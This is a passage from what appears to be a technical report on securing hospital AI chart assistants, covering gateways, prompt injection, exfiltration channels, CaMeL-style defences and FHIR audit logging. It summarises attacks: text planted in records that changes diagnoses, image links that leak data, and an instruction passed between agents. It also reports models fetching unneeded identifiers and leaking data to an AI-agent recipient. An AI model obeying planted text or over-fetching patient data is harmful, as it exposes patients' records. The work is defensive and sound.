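If the assistant's memory is cleared after each session, a clerk has to connect details from different sessions himself. He can do that with a notepad, so clearing the memory prevents accidental disclosure better than it prevents snooping. A more reliable fix is for any rule that masks a clinic's name to also mask every code that staff can look up to find the name.

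An assistant can retrieve too much data even when each call is allowed. The `lab_trend` function returns only one kind of result per call, but an assistant that called it once a second for all 200 approved tests would copy most of the patient's laboratory history in under four minutes. The gateway can count the charts and results that each user's assistant retrieves. It should count by day, because a per-session limit, like the risk score that Neupane and colleagues propose, resets with each new conversation. The cardiologist sees 14 patients in a clinic, so a limit of 30 charts a day would seldom get in her way. Without that limit, a malfunctioning assistant could retrieve all of the 370 or so charts she can access through her care relationships.

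### One patient's data in another patient's conversation

The cardiologist finishes with patient 4471, opens the chart of patient 5208 and continues the same conversation. She asks whether "the patient" can take simvastatin. Patient 4471's darunavir/cobicistat is still in the model's context, so the model warns her about an interaction with a drug that patient 5208 does not take. If she copies the warning into his chart, patient 4471's HIV treatment will be in his record. The gateway correctly permitted both sets of queries, and it cannot see the conversation.

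*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) describes a worse case in an application that writes medical reports, which Kearns tested with synthetic patients. The application created one conversation when it started and reused it for every request, so an instruction hidden in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report. Kearns removed this path by giving each agent a single call with no history.

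Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe agents with shared state that misapply one user's valid information to another without any attack. Long-term memory carries the same risk if the assistant searches one pooled store for everyone. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments on synthetic users in which any one of three measures blocked the leak: a separate store for each user, a filter on each entry's owner, or an ownership check on the search results. A hospital needs to label entries by patient as well as by user, because the facts about patients 4471 and 5208 come from the same cardiologist's sessions.

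The simplest rule is one patient per session. When the chart on the screen changes, the assistant discards the conversation, the stored results and any temporary files, and requests a new token. The cardiologist then can't ask in one conversation which of her 14 patients has the highest potassium, but the assistant can run 14 separate sessions and have ordinary code put the values in a table, so that no session contains two charts.

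Stored summaries also remain available after permission to read their source has ended. Suppose the assistant saves a summary of the addiction-clinic note in September and the patient withdraws her consent in October. The gateway will then refuse requests for the note, but the assistant can still quote the summary. The assistant's memory should hold only working preferences, such as the cardiologist's choice of units, and it should fetch facts about patients through the gateway each time.

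### An answer that reaches the wrong reader

The cardiologist asks the assistant to explain why she ordered the echocardiogram and to post the explanation in a message thread she shares with the billing clerk. The gateway checks her rights and returns the whole October note. The model's explanation mentions the HIV drug, and the clerk reads it.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule for personal assistants that take part in both private and group conversations. Each stored fact carries its audience, meaning the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The assistant may put the fact in the model's context only if every current viewer belongs to that audience:

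V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

Here V(C) is the set of people who can see conversation C, and Aud(F) is the audience of fact F. If the assistant can't tell who is in the conversation, it uses only public facts. The check comes before the model runs because, as Liu points out, redacting the answer afterward doesn't undo the model's exposure to the fact.

No forbidden fact entered the model's context in any of Liu's 79 synthetic scenarios. Liu acknowledges that the rule guarantees this result, so the test mainly shows that his software follows the rule. The test also relies on the messaging system to correctly identify everyone in the conversation.

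A hospital can use its existing access rules in place of recorded audiences. The assistant sends the gateway a list of the answer's readers before retrieving anything, and the gateway releases a record only if its rules would let every reader see it. The clerk may not read the October note, so the assistant has to base the explanation on the short form of approved tests and reasons that the hospital prepared for insurance appeals.

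The cardiologist often decides to forward an answer only after reading it. The assistant should therefore keep a list of the records used to write each answer. When she adds a recipient, the assistant checks with the gateway whether the recipient may read all of those records. If not, it writes a new answer from only the records the recipient may read. This is safer than searching the text for sensitive words, because the model may have paraphrased them.

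Models don't reliably decide who should receive patient data. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) gives an example in which a model had a patient's details, a data policy and a request for the details. It refused to disclose any of the nine fields. When the researchers changed one sentence to describe the recipient as an automated AI agent, the model disclosed all nine. One exchange doesn't establish a rate, but *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports a 68.8% leakage rate between agents across 1,000 scenarios. Checks on the final output alone missed 41.7% of the violations.

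An answer that contains no patient identifiers also doesn't show that the model read only what it needed. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, planted unique markers in the identifiers of 100 synthetic patients and gave five models clinical tasks that did not require those identifiers. With a privacy policy in the prompt, three of the models still fetched them in 10.5%, 18.8% and 24.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.8 never did, and GPT-5.5 stopped under the two strictest policies. The other three models fetched identifiers most often when the request claimed, without evidence, that somebody had approved the workflow. Under the strictest policy, between 48% and 93% of these three models' fetches left no marker in the answer, so a check on the output would have missed them.

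The researchers then put a check in front of each fetch. A fixed rule allowed identifiers only for the types of task that need them, and it blocked every unnecessary fetch and no necessary one. The researchers scored the rule against the same labels it used, so a hospital should expect some errors in its own list of tasks. But the gateway can apply such a list without a model, and the model cannot pass data it never fetched to the wrong reader.

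### Text in a record that steers the model

The gateway will deliver a referral letter that contains planted instructions, because the cardiologist is allowed to read that letter. A token limited to patient 4471 keeps the instructions from using the assistant as a confused deputy to open other patients' charts, but they can still change its answer or get it to send out data it already holds.

Several recent tests measure how often prompt injection works. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and hid it from the user. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) altered patients'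 messages in simulated consultations to make the model recommend an unsafe treatment, such as thalidomide in pregnancy. Kearns planted text in patients' records and in the notes attached to reference X-rays. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) attacked groups of agents that handle email, bank payments and travel bookings.

| Test | Location of the planted text | Models | Attacks that succeeded |
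|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Emails, files, web pages | 13 leading models | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Lee, Jun and colleagues | The patient's own message | 3 small models | 102 of 108 |
| Lee, Jun and colleagues | The patient's own message | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 14 of 15 |
| Kearns, original design | Free text in the patient's record | 5 small models | 42 of 100 |
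| Kearns, original design | Notes on reference X-rays | 5 small models | 31 of 100 |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, no added defence | Results returned by tools | 5 models, small to leading | 0% (GPT-5.5) to 36.1% (GPT-4.1) |

Attacks on the user's own message have the highest success rates because models are most likely to follow that message. In the test on the three larger models, malicious code in the browser changed the message before the model received it. The message does not pass through a gateway in front of the EHR, so the hospital has to protect the browser and the assistant separately. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) likewise found that direct instructions to medical agents generally worked better than text planted in notes or tool results.

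The competition's success rates look low because they are per attempt. Its attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often per attempt, but could keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Successes in the competition rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. The organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

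Newer models do better on some of these tests. None of the 949 attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues tried worked on GPT-5.5, and 1.5% worked on Claude Fable 5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the fixed set of attacks, since people who adapt their attacks have beaten every leading model in large tests. In DTap's medical tasks, a later model was better at clinical work but easier to manipulate.

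Kearns then rebuilt his application on the principle of least privilege. He divided the work among several agents, gave each one only the data and tools for its part, assembled the prompts on the server and blocked any tool call that was not on an approved list. The success rate of attacks aimed at something outside the report, such as disclosing data or misusing a tool, fell from 21.7% to 2.5%, and none disclosed a patient's record. In six of the seven attempts at tool misuse that the redesign stopped, the model still issued the forbidden call, and the application blocked it because it was not on the list.

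The redesign did little to stop attacks on the diagnosis itself. Text planted in the patient's record changed the reported Covid-19 result in 23 of 30 trials before the redesign and 22 of 30 after it. These attacks needed no extra data or tools, because writing a diagnosis was the agent's job. The most persistent ones imitated clinical authority. A tampered diagnosis discloses nothing, but it may be more dangerous for the patient than a disclosure. *MPIB* (2026), a collection of 9,697 medical test cases, therefore scores how much clinical harm an answer could do, as well as whether the attack worked.

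Screening the text for attacks helped only a little. Kearns's detector rejected 2 of the 20 record-text scenarios, both crude. A detector can also block legitimate questions when it correctly flags an attack. Two of the defences in *The Model Knows Better* (2026), a study of planted text in patient records, return no answer for a record they flag. Somebody who planted an obvious attack in patient 4471's chart could therefore stop the cardiologist's assistant from answering questions about that patient.

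Kearns suggests that ordinary code should write values from trusted tools into the report after the model has finished. He did not test this, but it suits the kidney question well. The assistant can display the creatinine results exactly as the gateway returned them, next to the model's explanation. If a planted sentence causes the model to wrongly report normal kidney function, the cardiologist will see results that contradict the explanation. Facts that appear only in notes have no such values to display, so the assistant should link each statement about them to its source sentence.

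### Removing the way out

An attacker can use text planted in a chart to obtain patient data only if the assistant has some channel to the outside. That channel is the only part of the attack that the hospital can remove, because the assistant needs the chart and the chart will always contain text from strangers.

Patient data can leak through email, but also through a web search, which sends the search terms to another company, or through a displayed answer containing an image that the browser fetches from an outside address. Kearns tried the image method by sending altered requests to his original application. For three of the five models, the report included the image link with patient data in it.

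The hospital can have the assistant switch off all outbound tools as soon as the gateway returns patient data, and keep them off until the session ends and the context is empty. The assistant should display answers without remote images. The hospital's firewall should also block every destination except the gateway and the company that hosts the model, because the firewall still works if the assistant has a bug.

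This restriction means the cardiologist can't have the assistant look up a new guideline on the web while it holds her patient's results. The hospital can keep its own copy of drug references and guidelines, or let her search in a separate session that has no patient data. If the assistant has to send a message out, for instance to an outside clinic, she should see its exact text and destination before she approves it.

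### Keeping the plan away from the text

A stronger defence is to stop the model that chooses the actions from reading untrusted text at all. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, works this way. *CaMeLoT* (2026), one of its successors, describes the parts. The clerk's appeal would run like this:

1. A planning model receives the clerk's request and a description of the available functions. It writes a short program and never sees the note:

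```
note   = get_note(claim_number)
reason = read(note, "Why was the echocardiogram ordered?")
save_draft(claim_number, reason)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the note through the gateway and stores it as a variable.

3. A second model reads the note and returns the reason. It has no tools, so an instruction in the note can't make it send or fetch anything.

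4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and who may read it. The reason inherits the labels of the note. Before every function call, the interpreter checks the labels against the hospital's policy, and it refuses to save the draft where unauthorised people could read it.

Planted text can still make the reason false, but it cannot add a fourth line to the program. The labels also deal with some mismatched recipients, because they stay attached to the data after the gateway releases it. CaMeL checks its policies at each call, and CaMeLoT adds checks on the plan before it runs.

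The labels can miss small leaks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL can lose track of information when a program takes one path instead of another. Suppose a plan flags the claim for review if the note mentions HIV. The clerk can't read the note, but he can see whether the flag is there. Many systems of this kind tolerate leaking a single yes-or-no fact per run, but in a hospital that fact may be the diagnosis.

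The protection also fails when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database got into the summary. The first agent included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and hides the data from the receiving agent's planner.

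In tests with 949 attacks, the average success rate across five models was 12.9% with no added defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, however, CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the corresponding drops were 13.4 points and a further 0.85, about 14 points in total.

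None of these tasks was clinical. Some of the loss arises because the planner writes code for data it hasn't seen, so it needs to know the format in advance. FHIR's typed records have a published format, which should help with laboratory results and prescriptions. A published format won't help with a request such as "follow up whatever the letter recommends", since nobody can plan that without reading the letter. The method therefore suits the clerk's predictable questions better than the cardiologist's.

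Simpler containment can have much smaller drawbacks. Kearns's redesign raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5% to 86.5%. It added between 5 and 72 seconds to the median report, depending on the model and the type of report, and raised the price by at most 20% for four of the five models. He compared it with a carelessly designed original, so a well-built assistant would have less to gain.

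### The six agencies' advice and the case for chart access

In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with national cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises organisations to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. It also says that until security practices and tests mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

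Much of the agencies' detailed advice matches the measures above. They recommend separate agents for separate functions, isolation between those agents, and access that grows in phases. They want a person to approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, including sending data out of the network. They say the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Taken literally, the advice on sensitive tasks rules out both of the hospital's assistants, because every chart is sensitive and nobody can answer the cardiologist's question about kidney function without the patient's chart. But denying the assistants access also has risks. A doctor with ten minutes and 1,240 results may overlook declining kidney function or an interaction with simvastatin. If the hospital offers no assistant, some clinicians will paste parts of the chart into tools the hospital doesn't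 control. Hospitals such as UCSF Health have evidently decided that a read-only connection is worth trying. There is still little evidence of benefit, and the physicians' ratings that OpenAI published do not show that patients did better or that the system would withstand an attack.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an agent. The agencies mean systems that plan, use tools and act without continuous human intervention. The cardiologist's assistant has little room to act if it reads one open chart, keeps no memory, has no outbound channel and shows its answer only to her. An overnight agent that reads every new result, writes summaries and messages patients fully fits the agencies' description. A hospital could follow the agencies' advice for the overnight agent and still let the cardiologist use her assistant.

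Better measurements would reduce the remaining uncertainty. Kearns used small models and a fixed set of attacks, and most of the tests on leading models involve office work or software. Hospitals need tests in which skilled attackers plant text in realistic notes, adapt it over many attempts and face the controls a hospital would run. Testers should report how many charts a successful attack exposed and how often it changed a clinical answer without the doctor noticing. The same doctors should also work through the cases without the assistant, to provide a baseline rate of missed results and interactions.

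On present evidence, the one-patient, read-only assistant seems a reasonable risk for treating clinicians. A successful attack can expose only a chart that its user may already read. The main remaining danger is a wrong answer, which is easier to catch when the results are displayed. An assistant that can reach 300,000 charts and also search the web is a much worse risk, and the agencies' advice should apply to it.

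## Audit logs: what to record and what they can reveal

Suppose a patient writes to the hospital because a neighbour who works there seems to know she has HIV. The privacy officer has to find out who saw her data, through which assistant, for what reason and under which rule. The gateway can record all of this if the assistant uses delegated access rather than a shared service account.

### One complete record

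FHIR has a record type for audit logs called AuditEvent. The example below records one search from the day the cardiologist asked about kidney function. Her assistant requested all of the patient's laboratory results, and the gateway removed the viral load because the patient had restricted it. The example uses FHIR release 4 and omits the addresses of the code systems.

```
{
  "resourceType": "AuditEvent",
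  "type": { "code": "rest" },
  "subtype": [{ "code": "search-type" }],
  "action": "E",
  "recorded": "2026-11-12T14:12:08Z",
  "outcome": "0",
  "agent": [
    { "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "IRCP" }] },
      "who": { "identifier": { "value": "user-20817" } },
      "role": [{ "text": "cardiologist" }],
      "requestor": true,
      "policy": ["urn:token:7be2c1", "urn:policy:version-37"],
      "purposeOfUse": [{ "coding": [{ "code": "TREATDS" }] }] },
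    { "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "110150" }] },
      "who": { "identifier": { "value": "chart-assistant" } },
      "requestor": false },
    { "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "110153" }] },
      "who": { "display": "assistant-server-2" },
      "requestor": false },
    { "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "110152" }] },
      "who": { "display": "fhir-server" },
      "requestor": false }
  ],
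  "source": { "observer": { "display": "gateway-1" } },
  "entity": [
    { "what": { "reference": "Patient/4471" },
      "type": { "code": "1" },
      "role": { "code": "1" } },
    { "type": { "code": "2" },
      "role": { "code": "24" },
      "description": "GET /Observation?patient=4471&category=laboratory",
      "query": "R0VUIC9PYnNlcnZhdGlvbj9wYXRpZW50PTQ0NzEmY2F0ZWdvcnk9bGFib3JhdG9yeQ==",
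      "detail": [
        { "type": "decision", "valueString": "permit, rule 14" },
        { "type": "released", "valueString": "1239" },
        { "type": "withheld", "valueString": "1, rule 212" }
      ] },
    { "what": { "identifier": { "value": "req-58801" } },
      "type": { "code": "XrequestId" } },
    { "what": { "identifier": { "value": "conv-3f9a" } },
      "type": { "code": "conversation" } }
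  ]
}
```

The four agents are the cardiologist (`IRCP`, for information recipient), the assistant (`110150`, for application) and the computers at each end of the connection. The `E` stands for "execute", FHIR's category for a search. The `query` field holds the request in base64, an encoding that preserves every character, and `description` repeats it in readable form.

The privacy officer can tell from this record that the cardiologist did not receive the viral load through this search. The record also shows that the assistant fetched 1,239 results for a question that six creatinine values could answer. Although nobody broke a rule, the hospital now knows which search function to narrow.

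### The IHE patterns

The layout is based on *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)*, a guide from Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an industry group that writes detailed guides to using standards such as FHIR. IHE has released BALP for trial implementation. It has a pattern for each basic operation and others that add details from the access token. A gateway can combine the two kinds in one record, as above.

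| Field in the token | What it holds | Where IHE puts it |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` and `sub` | The issuer and the user's ID | The user's `who` |
| `client_id` | The application's ID | The application's `who` |
| `jti` | The token's own ID | The user's `policy` |
| `subject_role` | The job role | The user's `role` |
| `purpose_of_use` | The purpose code | The user's `purposeOfUse` |
| `scope` | The access granted | Nowhere |

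If a token is stolen, an investigator needs its scopes to tell whether it gave access to one chart or 300,000. The hospital should add the missing scopes to the audit record or keep the authorization server's log, where investigators can look them up by token ID.

HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* calls for recording the complete request, including headers, unaltered in the `query` field to preserve evidence of misbehaving applications. But the headers normally contain the access token, and IHE warns against recording a whole token. The gateway should replace the token with its ID and record the rest of the request unchanged.

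HL7 also advises against copying search results into the log, since that would duplicate sensitive data and an investigator can run the search again. However, a repeated search returns the current chart under the current access rules, and either may have changed since the original search. A fair compromise is to store the ID and version number of every record released. If the gateway rewrites a search to exclude viral loads, it can log only the condition it added, not whether that condition excluded any results.

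When a search returns data about several patients, HL7 asks for a separate AuditEvent for each patient. A search that returns data about 14 patients therefore produces at least 14 audit records, and the hospital can show one patient the records about her without revealing the other patients.

The gateway should log refusals too. Five refused requests for a viral load from the clerk's assistant may mean that the clerk is snooping or that the model keeps retrying the request. Standards differ on how to mark a refusal. In IHE's pattern for decisions based on a patient's consent, "success" means permit and "failure" means deny. HL7's draft profile *StructureDefinition FASTConsentAuditEvent*, which builds on that pattern, uses "success" for any decision that the software completed, including a denial. A report that counted successes across both conventions would count some refusals as releases.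 The example therefore states the decision in words.

The request ID, `req-58801`, lets an investigator match the gateway's entry with the FHIR server's entry for the same request. One question can produce dozens of requests, so the record also needs an ID for the conversation. IHE has not yet defined a field for this, but an experimental branch of its guide stores a `traceparent`, a header that carries one ID through a series of related requests. Until something like it becomes standard, a hospital can use its own code, as the example does.

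HAPI FHIR's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP) Interceptor* creates audit records automatically. It fills in the server and the data accessed, but the hospital's programmers have to supply the identities of the user and the application. The sample code gives every request the same application name, which the programmers should replace. The included component for sending records holds them in memory, so a crash could lose them. A gateway should write each record to disk before releasing the data.

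### What HIPAA requires, and for how long

HIPAA's audit-control standard requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that "contain or use" electronic patient data (eCFR). A hospital that collects logs but never reads them does not meet the standard. Because the standard covers systems that "use" patient data, it applies to the assistant as well as the EHR.

According to HHS's *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017), the Security Rule does not specify what to log or how often to review the logs, and leaves both to the hospital's risk analysis. HHS does want hospitals to restrict access to the logs strictly and protect them from tampering. The current standard also accepts "procedural mechanisms". The pending revision would require organisations to deploy technology or technical controls, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Proposed Changes to the HIPAA Security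 Rule*, so a paper procedure alone would presumably no longer be enough.

If the HIPAA Security Rule requires a hospital to document an "action, activity or assessment", the hospital must keep a written record of it for six years. This requirement comes from 45 CFR 164.316, which Datica's *How long to keep medical records under HIPAA?* quotes. People often assume that it covers audit logs.

The argument that the HIPAA rule covers logs depends mainly on the word "activity". Schellman, an audit firm, notes that HHS describes audit trails as records of system activity, so one could read the rule as including them. Paubox's *How long should HIPAA compliance audit logs be kept* acknowledges that HIPAA sets no explicit period for logs and traces the habit of keeping them for six years to NIST guidance, which suggests that period for documentation of "actions and activities".

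But the six-year rule applies only to activity that the Security Rule requires a hospital to *document*. The audit-control standard requires mechanisms that record activity, but HHS accepts that it does not prescribe what they must record. Since a hospital seems to have no duty to keep an entry it had no duty to create, raw logs probably fall outside the rule. The rule does expressly require hospitals to document security incidents and their outcomes, so they must keep those reports for six years, and very likely reports of routine log reviews too.

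This fits the advice of John Moehrke, co-chair of HL7's security working group, in *FHIR Privacy and Security* (2024). He says hospitals may purge logs regularly after analysing them, while the resulting reports become permanent records.

AuditEvents are worth keeping for six years because patients can request an accounting of certain disclosures over that period, and HHS has six years to bring a penalty case. At 200,000 reads a day and 3 kilobytes per record, six years of records would take up only about 1.3 terabytes.

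### Making changes to the log detectable

HL7 notes that servers would not generally let anyone update or delete an AuditEvent, but an administrator who can edit the underlying database could still change or remove one, perhaps to protect a friend who looked up a neighbour's record.

A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the text produces a different one. The gateway computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

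hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Here ‖ means joining two pieces of text. If the administrator deletes the entry for 14:12, the next fingerprint no longer matches. He could hide the deletion by recomputing every later fingerprint, so the gateway has to copy the latest fingerprint to a system outside his control, such as write-once storage that another team runs. If it makes a copy every five minutes, he can alter without detection only the entries since the last copy, on average at most about 700 of the day's 200,000.

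The chain cannot show that an event was never logged, but the hospital can find missing entries by comparing logs from different systems. HL7 expects every system involved in an event to record it, and treats a missing record or conflicting details as a sign of a security problem. If the FHIR server logged 214 requests that the gateway did not, something is reaching the server by another route.

### Stored prompts as a second chart

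Developers like to save every prompt and answer because they need them to find out why an assistant went wrong. But each prompt contains whatever the gateway returned. If each of the assistants' 200,000 daily reads fetches one record, the saved prompts will gain 200,000 copies of chart records a day. The gateway's rules don't apply to these copies, so an engineer with access to the prompts could search them for "HIV" across all patients.

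The AuditEvent should therefore hold the conversation's ID but not its text. The hospital can keep the text in a separate encrypted store, under the same access rules as the chart, and delete it after perhaps 90 days unless an investigation is open. If the AuditEvent also holds a fingerprint of the text, the hospital can detect later changes to the transcript. The fingerprint should be keyed, because otherwise someone could guess a short answer and check the guess against it. Once the text is deleted, the privacy officer can still see what the gateway released but can no longer see what the user asked.

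AuditEvents are sensitive even without the text. A search for code `59419-2` shows that somebody looked for an HIV viral load. The example uses a number for the rule that withheld a result, because the label "HIV" would disclose the diagnosis to everyone who maintains the log.

### Finding improper access

The simplest way to find improper access is to flag anyone who exceeds a volume limit, such as 30 charts a day. This catches bulk copying. Peer comparison flags people whose access differs from that of others in the same job, such as a billing clerk who opens five times as many charts as his colleagues. Neither method would catch the neighbour, who may have opened just one chart on an otherwise normal day.

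Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre's *Explanation-Based Auditing* instead tries to establish why each access occurred. Their method relies on the fact that the hospital's database usually contains the reason. If the patient had an appointment with the cardiologist, the appointment explains why the cardiologist opened the chart. A general form of this explanation, called a template, looks like this:

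```
log.patient = appointment.patient
and  appointment.doctor = log.user
```

Longer templates pass through more tables, for example from an appointment to a doctor and then to a nurse who works with that doctor. An algorithm searches the database for templates that explain many accesses, so nobody has to write them by hand. It also infers which staff work together, since hospital departments often don't match actual teams. The method explained over 94% of accesses in data from the University of Michigan Health System, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest.

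Fabbri later founded a company, Maize Analytics, to sell the approach. Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), a one-page product summary, says the tool filters out 95–99% of accesses and ranks the rest by how suspicious they look. This is the developer's own figure, and it doesn't show how many improper accesses the filter discarded. A loose template such as "works with someone who treated the patient" would also explain an access by a colleague who opened the record out of curiosity.

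If the gateway's access rule already requires an appointment, an audit that looks for the same appointment will explain every read the rule allowed, so it can't flag any of them. The audit remains useful where the rules are broad, as with on-call doctors and billing clerks, and for emergency overrides, which are too common at some hospitals for each one to count as suspicious. It could also look for a narrower reason than the rule requires. For example, a billing clerk may be allowed to work on any claim, but a claim assigned to him explains his search much better than his job does.

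HL7 does not intend patients to read raw AuditEvents, but suggests giving them reports drawn from those events. Patients know things that no database holds, so Patient 4471, for example, would immediately recognise her neighbour's name in such a report.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the hospital's assistants make 200,000 reads a day and 20 of them are improper. A detector that catches 90% of the improper reads and wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones will raise 18 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones, so about 1 alert in 112 is correct. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the day's 2,018 alerts will take 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. Explanation-based auditing has the same problem, since a filter that explains 99% of reads still leaves 2,000 unexplained.

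Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only two real alerts. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

Judging all the reads for a question together helps more. If the assistants average 40 reads per question, the day's reads come from 5,000 questions, which the hospital can separate using conversation IDs and timestamps. The table assumes that each improper read belongs to a different question and that the detector's error rates stay the same.

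| | Judging each read | Judging each question |
|---|---|---|
| Total per day | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Real alerts | 18 | 18 |
| False alerts | 2,000 | 50 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 26% |

The error rates might well change in practice, because a question that triggers 40 reads has more ways to look odd. Even so, a team could check 68 alerts in under six hours.

### Baselines built on human clicks

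Hospitals have set their audit-log alarms based on how people click through records by hand. Suppose a cardiologist opens 10 screens for each of her 14 patients, which creates 140 log entries a day. If she instead asks an assistant four questions about each patient, and the assistant sends 12 queries per question, the log records 672 entries. An alarm set at three times the normal volume would go off for every doctor who used the assistant this way.

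Keeping separate baselines for people and assistants, and counting patients instead of entries, is better than letting the baseline rise to 672. With a baseline that high, a doctor could click through 50 strangers' charts by hand, adding 500 entries, and still look normal. The cardiologist sees 14 patients with or without the assistant, so using it doesn't raise the patient count. The hospital also needs to count the records released, because a search produces one entry whether it returns one result or 1,239.

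An alarm for access outside working hours has a similar problem, since an overnight agent reads everything at 3 a.m.

An assistant's reads are also weaker evidence of what the user meant to see. A user who clicks on a chart has normally chosen to open it, but an assistant's model generates its own queries and, as Lee, Banerjee and Lee found, may fetch data that the task does not need. Before accusing a clerk of looking for an HIV result, the privacy officer should read what the clerk asked the assistant.

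### Release, display and use

The AuditEvent proves that the gateway released 1,239 results to the cardiologist's assistant, but not that the cardiologist saw them. If the assistant's answer displayed only six creatinine values, it would be misleading to report to the patient that her cardiologist viewed 1,239 results.

When the assistant displays an answer, it can write a second AuditEvent that lists the records the answer shows or cites. HL7 counts exposing data to a user as an event worth logging. With both events, the hospital could tell the patient which results the assistant received and which appeared on the cardiologist's screen.

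No log can show how the model used the other 1,233 results. A low potassium value may have influenced its wording without appearing in the answer. The hospital could run the question again without that value, but the answer may vary between runs anyway, and the hosting company may have updated the model. The model's own explanation is not good evidence either, because it can be plausible without matching how the model reached the answer.

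### Marking what AI wrote

An answer may also end up in the patient's chart. The cardiologist's assistant cannot write to the chart, but the cardiologist can copy its summary into her note, where other clinicians and their assistants may treat it as her own work. HL7's draft guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* describes how to mark AI-generated material.

The simple way to mark AI output is with a security label, `AIAST`, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". The label can cover a whole record or a single field, but it does not identify the model or show whether a clinician checked the result. For those details, the guide uses Provenance, a FHIR record type that describes where data came from. A Provenance record can identify the model and its version, the prompt, the chart data supplied and the person who reviewed the output. Unlike an AuditEvent, it is meant for people who use the data. If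 the hospital learns that one version of a prompt led the model to confuse two units of measurement, it can search for and correct everything written with that version.

This works only if software adds the mark. When the cardiologist pastes text into a note, the EHR may be unable to identify its source. A Provenance record that lists the input data shows what the model received, but not which of that data it relied on.

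The guide also recommends storing prompts as DocumentReference records, the type hospitals use for clinical notes. A gateway rule that lets someone read notes could therefore release the prompts too, along with any chart data they contain. Before it starts saving prompts, the hospital should create a separate label for them and write a gateway rule for that label.

According to Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026), the guide had been through a ballot by August 2026 and its editors were working through the comments. They aimed to publish it as a standard for trial use, possibly after another ballot. The main open question was whether to require the label, which the current text leaves optional. Moehrke, who works on the guide, now leans towards requiring it, because without a guaranteed label, software has to look for a Provenance record every time. The editors had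 not covered chains of models, in which one model transcribes a visit and another extracts data from the transcript.

Two German medical practices, with about ten doctors in total, already use the guide. Their software transcribes speech, replaces identifying details, has a language model suggest FHIR records, and saves the ones the doctor approves, with Provenance attached. The developer, Malte Sussdorff, said adding the guide took about an hour of planning with an AI agent and a day of implementation. He had not yet added the label, but decided during the meeting to add it.

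## Testing the gateway before and after launch

A hospital can test every combination of role and record type because the gateway's rules are deterministic, whereas tests of the assistant can only estimate how it will behave.

### The test matrix

Suppose the hospital starts with four roles (cardiologist, emergency doctor, nurse and billing clerk), three care relationships (treating the patient, covering for a colleague, and none) and two purposes (treatment and payment). It sorts the chart into 12 record types: demographics, routine laboratory results, HIV results, vital signs, prescriptions, allergies, diagnoses, ordinary notes, psychiatric notes, addiction-clinic notes, claims and insurers' replies. That makes 4 × 12 × 3 × 2 = 288 cases, each with an expected result of permit, mask or deny. Here are seven of them, for a synthetic patient who has signed no consent forms:

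| Role | Record type | Care relationship | Purpose | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | Routine laboratory results | Treating | Treatment | Permit |
| Cardiologist | Routine laboratory results | None | Treatment | Deny |
| Cardiologist | Routine laboratory results | Treating | Payment | Deny |
| Cardiologist | Addiction-clinic notes | Treating | Treatment | Deny |
| Billing clerk | Claims | None | Payment | Mask all but the claim under appeal |
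| Billing clerk | HIV results | None | Payment | Deny |
| Billing clerk | HIV results | Treating | Treatment | Deny |

The last case should never arise, but a wrong entry in the staff directory could cause it. The privacy officer and a clinician should fill in the expected results from the hospital's written policy. If the programmer who wrote the rules also writes the expected results, any misreading of the policy will appear in both and the test will still pass.

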